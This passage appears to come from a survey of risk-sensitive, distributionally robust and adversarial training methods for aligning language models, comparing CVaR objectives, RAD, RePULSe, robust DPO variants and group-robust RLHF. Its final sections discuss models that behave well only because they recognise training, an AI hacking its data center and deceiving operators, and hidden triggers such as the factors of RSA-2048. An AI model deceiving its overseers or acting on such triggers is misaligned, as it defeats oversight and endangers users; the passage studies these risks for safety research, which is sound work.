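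The policy receives α through its attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. It stores five sets of adjustments to some of these layers' parameters, and a small network converts α into a mixture of the five. The additions increase the parameter count by about 1% and training time by about 8%. Writing the desired risk level into the prompt added less overhead but gave weaker control.

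Liu and colleagues trained the policy at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The policy nearly matched models trained separately for each test value. On film reviews, its CVaR was 0.67 at α = 0.2 and 0.90 at α = 0.8, compared with 0.68 and 0.91 for the specialized models. When a separate language model judged safety on a harmlessness task, the specialized models won 52% to 57% of comparisons.

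The same tests included policies trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at one fixed α. The table compares the extremes. Film reviews get a score from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the harmlessness score is a cost model's output with the sign reversed, so higher is better for both.

| CVaR measured at | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, trained at α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
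| Film reviews, trained at α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Harmlessness, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The theory predicts that tail training improves the worst responses but lowers quality in the bulk of them, and on film reviews each policy does score higher at its own end of the range. With standard deviations of about 0.25 across five runs, the 0.37-point gap at α = 0.2 is probably real, but the 0.10-point gap at α = 0.8 could easily be noise. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that tail training lowered quality in the bulk of responses.

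On harmlessness, the tail-trained policy scores higher throughout, with standard deviations of only about 0.2. This is harder to explain, because a policy trained at α = 0.9 should do well when tested at α = 0.8. Perhaps most responses become safe early in training, so nearly all the remaining improvement has to come from fixing failures, and a method that concentrates on them makes faster progress. The result doesn't prove that tail training also produces the higher mean. The α = 0.9 policy's mean would be higher if its best fifth of responses outscored the other policy's best fifth by more than 1.6 points.

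These results are for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. The harmlessness score does not measure helpfulness, so a policy could raise it by refusing more requests.

### One threshold for all prompts, or one for each

Giving every prompt its own threshold, as Liu and colleagues do, can hide a prompt that the model always gets wrong. For example, one prompt in 1,000 might always score −50 while every response to the others scores 8.

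| α | Tail taken per prompt, then averaged | Tail pooled over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.94 | 7.94 |
| 0.1 | 7.94 | 7.42 |
| 0.01 | 7.94 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 7.94 | −50 |

The difference comes from the threshold in the formula. Every response to the bad prompt scores −50, so the best threshold for that prompt is also −50 and no response falls short of it. A per-prompt objective therefore gives this failure the same weight as the ordinary average does, however small α is. A pooled objective uses one threshold for all prompts, and with a threshold of 8, each response to the bad prompt falls 58 points short.

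The pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the per-prompt CVaRs, because the separate thresholds can all be set to the shared one, and other settings may give a higher value. The two are equal when every prompt has the same distribution of scores. For instance, if every prompt produces a −50 once in 1,000 responses, both are −50 at α = 0.001.

For a chatbot with a blind spot, such as one drug interaction it always gets wrong, the pooled version is better. But some prompts get low scores whatever the model does, because the task is hard or because the reward model scores that kind of prompt low. These prompts can fill the pooled tail and leave no room for failures that training could fix. Per-prompt tails avoid this problem but need more responses to each prompt. At α = 0.01, 100 responses to a prompt contain on average one from its tail. A threshold network reduces the number of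 responses needed by sharing information between similar prompts, but it still needs enough bad responses to learn from.

### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR emphasizes bad outcomes in an extreme way, by ignoring everything outside the tail. A spectral risk measure is more flexible. It is a weighted average of outcomes ranked from best to worst, with weights that average to 1 and never decrease toward the worst end. The mean and CVaR are special cases. Another example is a linear weighting, which rises from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the median and 2 for the worst.

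Chittepu and colleagues use such weights in a training method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Like Safe RLHF, RAD maximizes expected reward, but instead of limiting average cost, it compares the whole cost distribution of the policy in training with that of a fixed reference model.

The comparison is based on first-order stochastic dominance. The costs of each model's responses are sorted from lowest to highest and compared position by position. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at any position, the new policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm. This is a stronger condition than a lower average, because a lower cost at one position cannot make up for a higher cost at another.

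Real distributions often cross, so that neither dominates. RAD therefore uses a looser requirement:

∫ w(q)·(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest, and w(q) is the weight at that position. The left side adds up the improvements over the reference. The developer chooses the minimum, κ.

This requirement counts improvements but ignores deteriorations, and with equal weights it can be weaker than a limit on the average. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, and a new policy has a cost of −20 on 90% of responses and 100 on the other 10%. The new policy's improvements total 18, which meets a minimum of 10, even though its worst responses are far more harmful. Its average cost is −8, which would fail the matching Safe RLHF limit of −10. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee that the weighted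 risk falls by κ holds only if no position gets worse, but they report that these deteriorations typically shrink toward zero as training converges.

RAD was tested on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three training runs. According to the cost model, 55% of the starting model's responses were safe, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The table shows RAD with five weightings. Power and exponential weightings rise smoothly toward the worst costs. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

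| Weighting | Safe responses | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | Similar | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Linear | 94% | Lower | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| CVaR | 97% | Lower | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Power | 96% | Similar | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The CVaR version cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3% and did better than Safe RLHF on its own tail measure. But as critics of tail objectives expect, its average cost was higher and its responses won fewer helpfulness comparisons.

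The power and exponential versions are more encouraging because they were nearly as safe and about as helpful as Safe RLHF, with no clear difference in average cost. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the rest may therefore provide most of the benefit. A version that put all its weight near a single quantile was the least safe, at 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

The equal-weight version did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from emphasizing the tail rather than from comparing distributions. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead is smaller than the variation between runs. The power version has a larger lead. However, the Wang distortion, another smooth weighting, produced 96% safe responses in the main test but won only about as often as it lost on HarmBench. The main safety figures also come from the cost model that RAD trained against, and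 they count unsafe responses without measuring their severity.

### Learning to sample bad answers

All these methods depend on the policy producing bad responses during training, because reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy samples it. As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer and the policy gets fewer corrections, although it may still produce some bad responses across millions of conversations.

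Greenberg and colleagues deal with this by making the environment harder, for example by placing guards in the maze more often, and then correcting for the change mathematically. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to train more often on difficult prompts. That helps when failures cluster on certain prompts, but does little when a model occasionally answers an ordinary prompt badly.

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write the bad answers. Its target is a distribution proportional to

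π(y|x)·exp(−c·r(x,y))

where c is a positive constant. A response ranks highly if the policy π might plausibly give it and the reward r is low. With c = 0.3, a response that scores 10 points lower than another gets about 20 times as much weight, if the policy is equally likely to give either. Because the formula includes π, the second model follows the policy as it changes and keeps looking for whatever failures remain.

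In each training step, the policy first writes responses and learns from their rewards in the usual way, which protects average quality. The second model then writes low-reward responses, the algorithm reweights them to match the target more closely, and the policy is trained to produce them less often. The second model's training objective encourages it to cover many kinds of bad answer, because a model that repeated a single kind would be much less useful.

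Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a problem small enough to check exactly. A small model, DistilGPT2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), and a completion counted as bad if it contained anything on a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the total probability of bad completions, then almost stopped improving. RePULSe reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

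The next experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad responses, especially where bad responses were rarest. Measuring CVaR instead of that frequency led to similar conclusions. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better, although that test covered only ten prompts.

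The second model roughly doubles the computation in each step. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. It still outperformed the other methods, but mainly because the policy had almost finished improving. With weaker KL penalties, the policy had more room to improve, and RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that made twice as many updates.

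The method may also be least effective on the models where developers need it most, because a model that already behaves well produces few bad responses for the second model to learn from. The largest model in any of these tail-training experiments has 8 billion parameters, so the experiments leave open whether the approach works on a frontier system whose failures are much rarer. A second model at that scale could also do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it, because it would be a capable model trained to write harmful answers.

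### When the low score is a mistake

A tail objective selects the lowest-scoring responses, including any that the reward model scored low by mistake. Suppose a reward model scores a policy's responses at 8 but wrongly gives −50 to one harmless response in 1,000. The mean falls by 0.06 points, while CVaR at α = 0.01 falls by 5.8. The misscored responses make up a tenth of the tail, and training will push the policy away from them even though they are harmless.

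*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyzes a more hostile case, in which an adversary reverses some of the human comparisons. CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by as much as 1/α, so the same error can do far more damage than it would under an average. The paper proves an upper bound on the total amount by which a learning algorithm falls short of the best possible policy. The part of the bound due to sampling noise grows with √(1/α), and the part due to reversed comparisons grows with 1/α, so going from α = 1 to α = 0.01 multiplies them by 10 and 100 respectively. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in known features, so these factors are only a rough guide to language models.

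Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar behavior, where one false label could change the estimated reward most. This consistently reduced the losses in simulations with four kinds of attack. The method has a drawback for rare failures, because a new kind of failure is unfamiliar by definition, so the algorithm would also discount the first accurate human judgments of it.

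## The case for optimizing against shifted distributions and the worst-off group

Tail objectives guard against failures that already occur at some rate on the training distribution, and that rate can change after release. A company might tune a chatbot mainly on requests from software engineers and later offer it to patients, schoolchildren and people in other countries. Failures that occurred in 1% of responses during testing could occur in 10% of responses to those users.

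Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains for that possibility. Developers state an uncertainty set U, the set of data distributions they want to guard against, and look for the model parameters θ that solve

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[loss]

The loss can be any measure of poor performance, such as a score with its sign reversed. The inner maximum acts like an adversary that picks the distribution Q in U on which the model does worst. If U contains only the training distribution P, the formula reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training to minimize the average loss. DRO methods differ mainly in which distributions they include in U.

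### What the adversary may change

Suppose the adversary can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. To minimize the mean score, the adversary raises the probabilities of outcomes to that limit, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities add up to 1. These outcomes originally had a total probability of α, because α × 1/α = 1. The new mean is therefore the average score over the worst fraction α of the original distribution, so this form of DRO is the same as optimizing CVaR.

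Suppose model A scores 8 on 99% of responses and −50 on the other 1%. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make failures ten times as common, which gives them a weight of 0.1 and leaves 0.9 for the 8s. A's CVaR is the resulting mean, 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 8 = 2.2. Model B scores 7 on every response, so its mean stays at 7 under any reweighting.

Because of this equivalence, a developer who thinks failure-causing requests could become ten times as common after release has a reason to choose α = 0.1. This interpretation applies only to pooled CVaR. When a method takes the tail separately for each prompt, the adversary can make bad responses more likely on every prompt but can't change how often each prompt appears.

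Many DRO methods limit the adversary's total change instead of the change to each outcome. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, the same quantity that the KL penalty in RLHF applies to policies. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, build on a standard formula for the highest loss the adversary can cause:

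min_{λ > 0} {λ·log E_P[exp(loss/λ)] + λρ}

Here ρ is the limit on the divergence. The first term is a log-mean-exponential of the loss, which is close to the mean loss when λ is large and to the maximum loss when λ is small. The worst distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(loss/λ).

For model A, a limit of ρ = 0.144 gives 2.2, the same as CVaR at α = 0.1. At these settings, the two criteria differ greatly in how they handle rarer failures.

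| Mean score of model A | Fails 1 time in 100 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under P | 7.42 | 7.99 |
| Worst case, each probability at most 10 times higher | 2.2 | 7.94 |
| Worst case, KL divergence at most 0.144 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

In the right-hand column, the KL adversary makes failures about 300 times as common, because raising a tiny probability adds little divergence, and this puts A below B's 7. But neither adversary can add an outcome that has zero probability under P. In training, P is the collected data, so a failure that never appears in the data gets no weight.

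A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary turn a prompt into a similar one that nobody collected. It limits the total distance that examples move, weighted by their probability, so the adversary can change every example a little or a few examples a lot. Distance between texts is hard to define. A reworded question should be close to the original, but changing one word can turn a harmless chemistry question into a dangerous one.

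### Robust versions of preference training

Several robust methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. When people prefer response y_w to response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average of this loss, so it fits the preferences of whoever supplied the data.

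*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average-case objective with a worst case over shifts in the prompts, responses and preferences. Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a large model, so the paper uses two approximations.

KLDPO uses a KL ball. It weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ) and minimizes the weighted loss, which prepares the model for a population in which the comparisons it currently gets wrong are more common. A lower τ makes the weighting more extreme. Some of the experiments use τ = 0.005, and by this formula a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times as much weight.

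WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein ball, adds a penalty to the average loss in proportion to how steeply the loss changes when the examples change slightly. This penalty raises the loss of a model that gets a comparison right but would get a near-copy wrong.

The robust versions may need more data. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the error in their learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The matching rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust versions and four times as much for ordinary DPO. It is not yet known whether a better proof would close the gap.

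To test the methods under a known shift, the researchers trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually changed the test preferences to reward anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences, and much worse as they moved away. Both robust methods stayed stable and beat DPO under the shift. In another test, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures that were mostly absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

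Results on standard benchmarks are more mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on instruction following (72–75% versus 62%) and mathematics (22–24% versus 3%), but lower on multistep reasoning (34–36% versus 44%). A 1-billion-parameter model scored 7–8% in mathematics after DPO in the same study, so DPO probably damaged the larger model, and part of KLDPO's lead may come from avoiding that damage.

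### When a high loss means a bad label

KLDPO assumes that a comparison with a high loss deserves more attention. But the loss may be high because someone clicked the wrong button. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed a method called Dr. DPO for data with reversed labels. Its loss is

−β′·log E[exp(−loss/β′)]

This resembles the log-mean-exponential for a KL ball, but with the signs reversed, so it gives more weight to comparisons with low losses. In Wu and colleagues' example, two comparisons have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the weighting with β′ = 0.1 gives them weights of about 2 and 0. KLDPO with τ = 0.1 would give them 0 and 2. The weighting is therefore the most favorable reweighting of the data for the model, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a worst case.

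They tested it with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, reversing some of the training labels at random. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judges the model's response better than the dataset's preferred response.

| | DPO | Dr. DPO |
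|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no labels reversed | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy, 40% reversed | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Win rate, no labels reversed | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Win rate, 40% reversed | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO does better even without added errors, perhaps because the original data already contain some. Its win rate also rises when 40% of the labels are wrong. This is hard to explain, so the size of that gain may be unreliable.

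Label noise and neglected minorities can look the same in the data. If 20% of people prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, a model that has learned the majority's preference will have a high loss on the minority's comparisons. KLDPO would give those comparisons more weight, while Dr. DPO would give them very little. A developer can't tell from the loss alone which method is right.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guards against wrong labels without identifying them. The method trains a model on rankings of several responses and assumes that an adversary may replace each ranking with probability ρ. The loss is 1 − ρ times the loss on the observed ranking plus ρ times the loss on the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the model's own ranking. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, the model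 learns to give the observed preference a 90% probability instead of nearly 100%. In the paper's experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

### Training for the worst-off group

If developers know which group each comparison comes from, they can restrict the adversary to changing the mix of groups. Group DRO solves

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g·L_g(θ)

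where L_g is the average loss on group g and the weights q_g add up to 1. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model minimizes the worst group's average.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this to DPO and a related method. Instead of switching abruptly between groups, they use multiplicative weights:

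1. Draw a comparison at random from the training data and compute the loss.
2. Multiply its group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment and a correction factor keeps small groups from falling behind. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the policy on that comparison, with a larger step if its group has a higher weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4. With η = 0.5, each round raises the first group's weight relative to the second's by 28%, and after ten rounds the first group has 92% of the total weight. If training brings its loss below the other group's, its share starts to fall.

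Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to prefer each country's most common answer to another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, robust training lowered the worst country's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. It shifted weight toward the two countries on which the model was least accurate at the start.

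The prompt named the country, so the model could in principle learn a different answer for each country. A chatbot that doesn't know who is asking may have to choose between those answers. Ramesh and colleagues note that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

### The majority's loss and the minority's gain

RLHF with a single reward model is inherently biased toward the majority. If 80% of people always prefer answer 1 and 20% prefer answer 2, answer 1 wins 80% of the pooled comparisons. The reward model scores it higher, and the policy learns to give it to everyone.

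In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turn this into what they call an impossibility result. They use one group's own reward to compare the policy that RLHF learns from pooled data with the best policy for that group. The pooled policy falls short by at least a constant times ε(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the population and, with two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. This minimum shortfall is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences.

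If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, any shared policy will disappoint at least one of them, so the theorem doesn't show that some other single policy could satisfy everyone. A worst-group objective changes how much each group is disappointed.

The proposed alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group and doesn't require the groups to be defined in advance. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

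Chakraborty and colleagues first measured the problem with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. They trained one reward model on data that contained the groups in different ratios and tested how often it predicted each group's choices. The last two columns of the table below give the average accuracy for a population with the stated ratio.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average, pooled data | Average, 1:1 data |
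|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% | 67.1% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip. Switching to balanced data would lower accuracy for the majority by 4.8 points and raise it for the minority by 28.4. Because the majority is so much larger, average accuracy over all users would still fall by 1.8 points. At 2 to 1, balancing the data raises both accuracy for the minority and the average.

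GPT-4 judged whether each group would prefer the finished policies' answers to those of the 7-billion-parameter starting model. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 54.5–57.8% of comparisons for the first group and 55.6–60.0% for the second. Policies trained with a single reward model, on data with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority preferences, won 54.0–56.0% for the majority and only about 45–46% for the minority.

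That comparison overstates the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF, which appears to have had equal numbers of users from each group. Against a single reward model trained on 1:1 data, the advantage shrinks to 1–2 points for the first group and 2–8 for the second. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

The majority wasn't visibly worse off in these tests, but some of the preferences were easy to combine. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. Groups that disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a medical question would face a harder trade-off.

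MaxMin-RLHF also has to identify the worst-off group, but preference comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores could stop the method from treating that group as the worst off. Group DPO avoids this problem by comparing losses instead of rewards, but a group can have a high loss for reasons that training can't fix.

### When one group takes over

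Suppose one group's labels are no better than coin flips. No model can reliably get its average loss on new comparisons from that group below log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a model that guesses. Even if other groups' losses could fall to 0.3, the worst-group objective doesn't improve when they fall below 0.69. Multiplicative weights would move almost all the training effort to the group that can't improve.

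A task that is too hard for the model has the same effect, and so does a group whose wishes conflict with everyone else's. When a group is small, the model may also train so heavily on its few dozen comparisons that it memorizes them.

Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem for individual examples. Under a KL ball, an example's weight grows exponentially with its loss, so a few mislabeled examples can dominate training. Their method, DoRA, trains classifiers to estimate how closely each response resembles those that people prefer. It multiplies each loss by a factor based on these estimates before applying the exponential, so an example that seems mislabeled gets less weight even if its loss is high.

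The gains over ordinary DPO were modest. DoRA raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 74.8% to 75.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A different robust method reached 77.8% with the Mistral model. DoRA's classifiers are trained on the dataset's own preference labels, so they could misclassify an unusual preference as a bad example.

Another remedy is to measure how much the model could still improve on each group. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoMixAlign, which trains a specialist model on each data source and compares the main model's loss with the specialist's. A specialist can't predict random labels either, so the group with random labels would have an excess loss near zero and would no longer dominate. This handles noise and difficulty well but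 requires an extra model for every source. It doesn't resolve conflicts between groups, because a specialist can satisfy its own group completely, which raises the shared model's excess loss.

Ramesh and colleagues also offer a version of their objective that lets developers balance worst-group performance against the average, though they leave open how to set that balance.

### Using a worst-group method to raise the average

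Groups can be sets of problems as well as sets of people. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running estimate of how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. It sorts problems into bins by this rate and moves them between bins as the model improves. Bins with a higher average loss get larger policy updates.

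The researchers compared it with ordinary group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The table gives pass@8, the share of benchmark problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary training | Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
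| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

These figures are averages, so a worst-group method improved the measure that critics expect it to lower. This is probably because ordinary training wastes compute on problems the model already solves. When every attempt at a problem is correct, all of them get the same score, and the model learns almost nothing from comparing them. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may make them somewhat optimistic.

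It is less clear that the gains come from protecting the worst group. A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights alone and varies the number of attempts per problem within the same total budget, yet its relative gains were about as large, at 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%.

The loss that sets Prompt-GDRO's weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. The training method rescales the scores for each problem so that they average zero, so just before an update, easy and hard problems have the same loss, apart from a KL penalty. As a result, the bins that get the most weight may not be the ones the model solves least often.

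A smaller test on the MATH benchmark directly measured the model's accuracy on its worst group. With one attempt per problem, accuracy was 33.9% under ordinary training, 37.7% with a more standard form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The standard form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24. Prompt-GDRO averages losses over time and caps the weights, which makes it harder for a few noisy groups to dominate training.

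### A worst group that keeps changing

The worst group at the start of training may not be the worst later. Zang and colleagues found that the worst data source changed on average 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning. A method that adds up losses over the whole run can react too slowly to these changes. In one experiment with two sets of puzzles, such a method kept favoring the initially harder set even after the other set had become harder.

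The proposed method, DUCB-OGD, keeps a moving average of each source's loss, weighted toward recent batches. It adds a margin for uncertainty, which grows while a source goes unused, and draws the next batch from the source with the highest total. An ordinary training step follows. The method needs no extra evaluations, and in a timing test each step took about as long as with uniform sampling.

Zang and colleagues prove that the average gap between the worst source's loss and the best achievable value shrinks roughly as (K/T)^(1/4), for K sources and T steps. Halving this bound takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so the experiments provide better evidence about language models.

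| Training and model | Worst source, uniform sampling | Worst source, DUCB-OGD | Mean, uniform sampling | Mean, DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| DPO, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
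| Reinforcement learning, GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

The worst score rises in all six settings, by between 1.4 and 7 points. The mean rises in three and falls in three, never by more than 1.5 points. Zang and colleagues report that the Qwen DPO model gained an average of 2.6 points on the worst source across three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0. AutoMixAlign did slightly better on that model, with 80.3% on the worst source and a mean of 82.4%, but it required training three specialist models first.

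The small changes in the mean can hide larger losses for the better-performing source. Each fine-tuning result averages scores on two benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for following instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lower score rose by 1.4 points while the higher one fell from 51.6% to 47.3%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to fail at one task than at the other, which neither the mean nor the minimum measures.

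## The case for training against failures found by search

Tail and group objectives change how much each training example counts, so they cannot correct a failure that never occurs in the training data. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person, an algorithm or another model) searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, including inputs missing from that data. Developers train the model to behave well on those inputs, then repeat the search.

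Training against failures found by search is, in principle, distributionally robust optimization with an uncertainty set that contains every input the adversary could produce. But the model trains only on the failures the search finds, so the result depends on how good the search is.

### Why an average guarantee may be too weak

Paul Christiano argues that averages are enough when mistakes are small and correctable, but not when a powerful system could fail catastrophically and do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it. Good average performance on the training distribution does not rule out such a failure, because the system may fail on unfamiliar inputs, or very occasionally on familiar ones. Ziegler told Filan that the two main parts of alignment are therefore judging a system's outputs well enough to train it and preventing catastrophes.

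*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) estimates the chance that a model will fail in use after passing all its tests. Suppose a model passes n independent tests and people then use it m times under the same conditions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the chance of at least one failure in use is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, that chance is about 1% over 10,000 uses and 99.9% over a billion. If a disaster requires two failures, the 1% drops to roughly 0.01%, which is why average-case objectives work better when people can recover from a single mistake. Hubinger considers the starting assumption conservative, but the calculation is also optimistic because real use rarely matches the tests exactly.

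Developers could add a large penalty for catastrophic behavior to the reward. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this but doubts it would be enough. The penalty affects only how the model behaves in situations that arise in training, and a model can learn to behave well in those situations for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. In the extreme case, a deceptive model would behave well because it recognized that it was in training.

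Christiano has proposed three ways to get a stronger guarantee: adversarial training, interpretability and verification. Interpretability, or transparency, means examining a model's internal workings to predict when it would fail. Verification means proving mathematically that no input makes the model misbehave. Developers could combine these methods, for example by using interpretability to show an adversary where to search. Christiano wrote in 2018 that all three looked very difficult, and that this problem was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might turn out to be impossible.

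### What counts as acceptable

No model can give a good answer to every possible input, so a worst-case requirement has to ask for less. Christiano's proposal is to require "acceptable" behavior, a standard that has to meet two conditions:

1. People would be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average.
2. Requiring acceptable behavior everywhere does not make a hard training problem much harder.

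Training against failures found by search still measures helpfulness by the average and uses the worst case only to check whether the model violates a constraint. Safe RLHF starts from a similar constraint, that no response may be harmful, but replaces it with a limit on average harmfulness. Adversarial training keeps the original constraint and searches for violations.

Hubinger counts honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as acceptable, but deceiving the developers as unacceptable. This standard should be easy to meet, because a model can always do nothing and because the most worrying catastrophes require skill to cause. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that hacks the data center it runs in and feeds its operators false information. A system needs no extra ability to avoid doing this.

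Whether this training demands little of a model depends on which failures developers class as unacceptable. A wrong diagnosis can be an honest mistake, so a model could meet Hubinger's standard and still give a patient dangerous advice. If developers classed every such error as unacceptable, the model would need much more medical knowledge or would have to decline many medical questions. The argument is therefore more convincing for deception and sabotage than for honest mistakes.

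### Triggers that nobody can construct

Adversarial training can guarantee acceptable behavior only if the search covers every kind of failure. Christiano illustrates the difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 25th would then take just over a year, and a thousand times more computing power would find only about ten more. Real use is far more varied than any training procedure, so it would probably expose failures that the search had missed.

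Some failures have triggers that an adversary cannot produce, however long it searches. Christiano imagines a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the input. If someone publishes the factors years later, they may appear in the model's input and cause it to misbehave.

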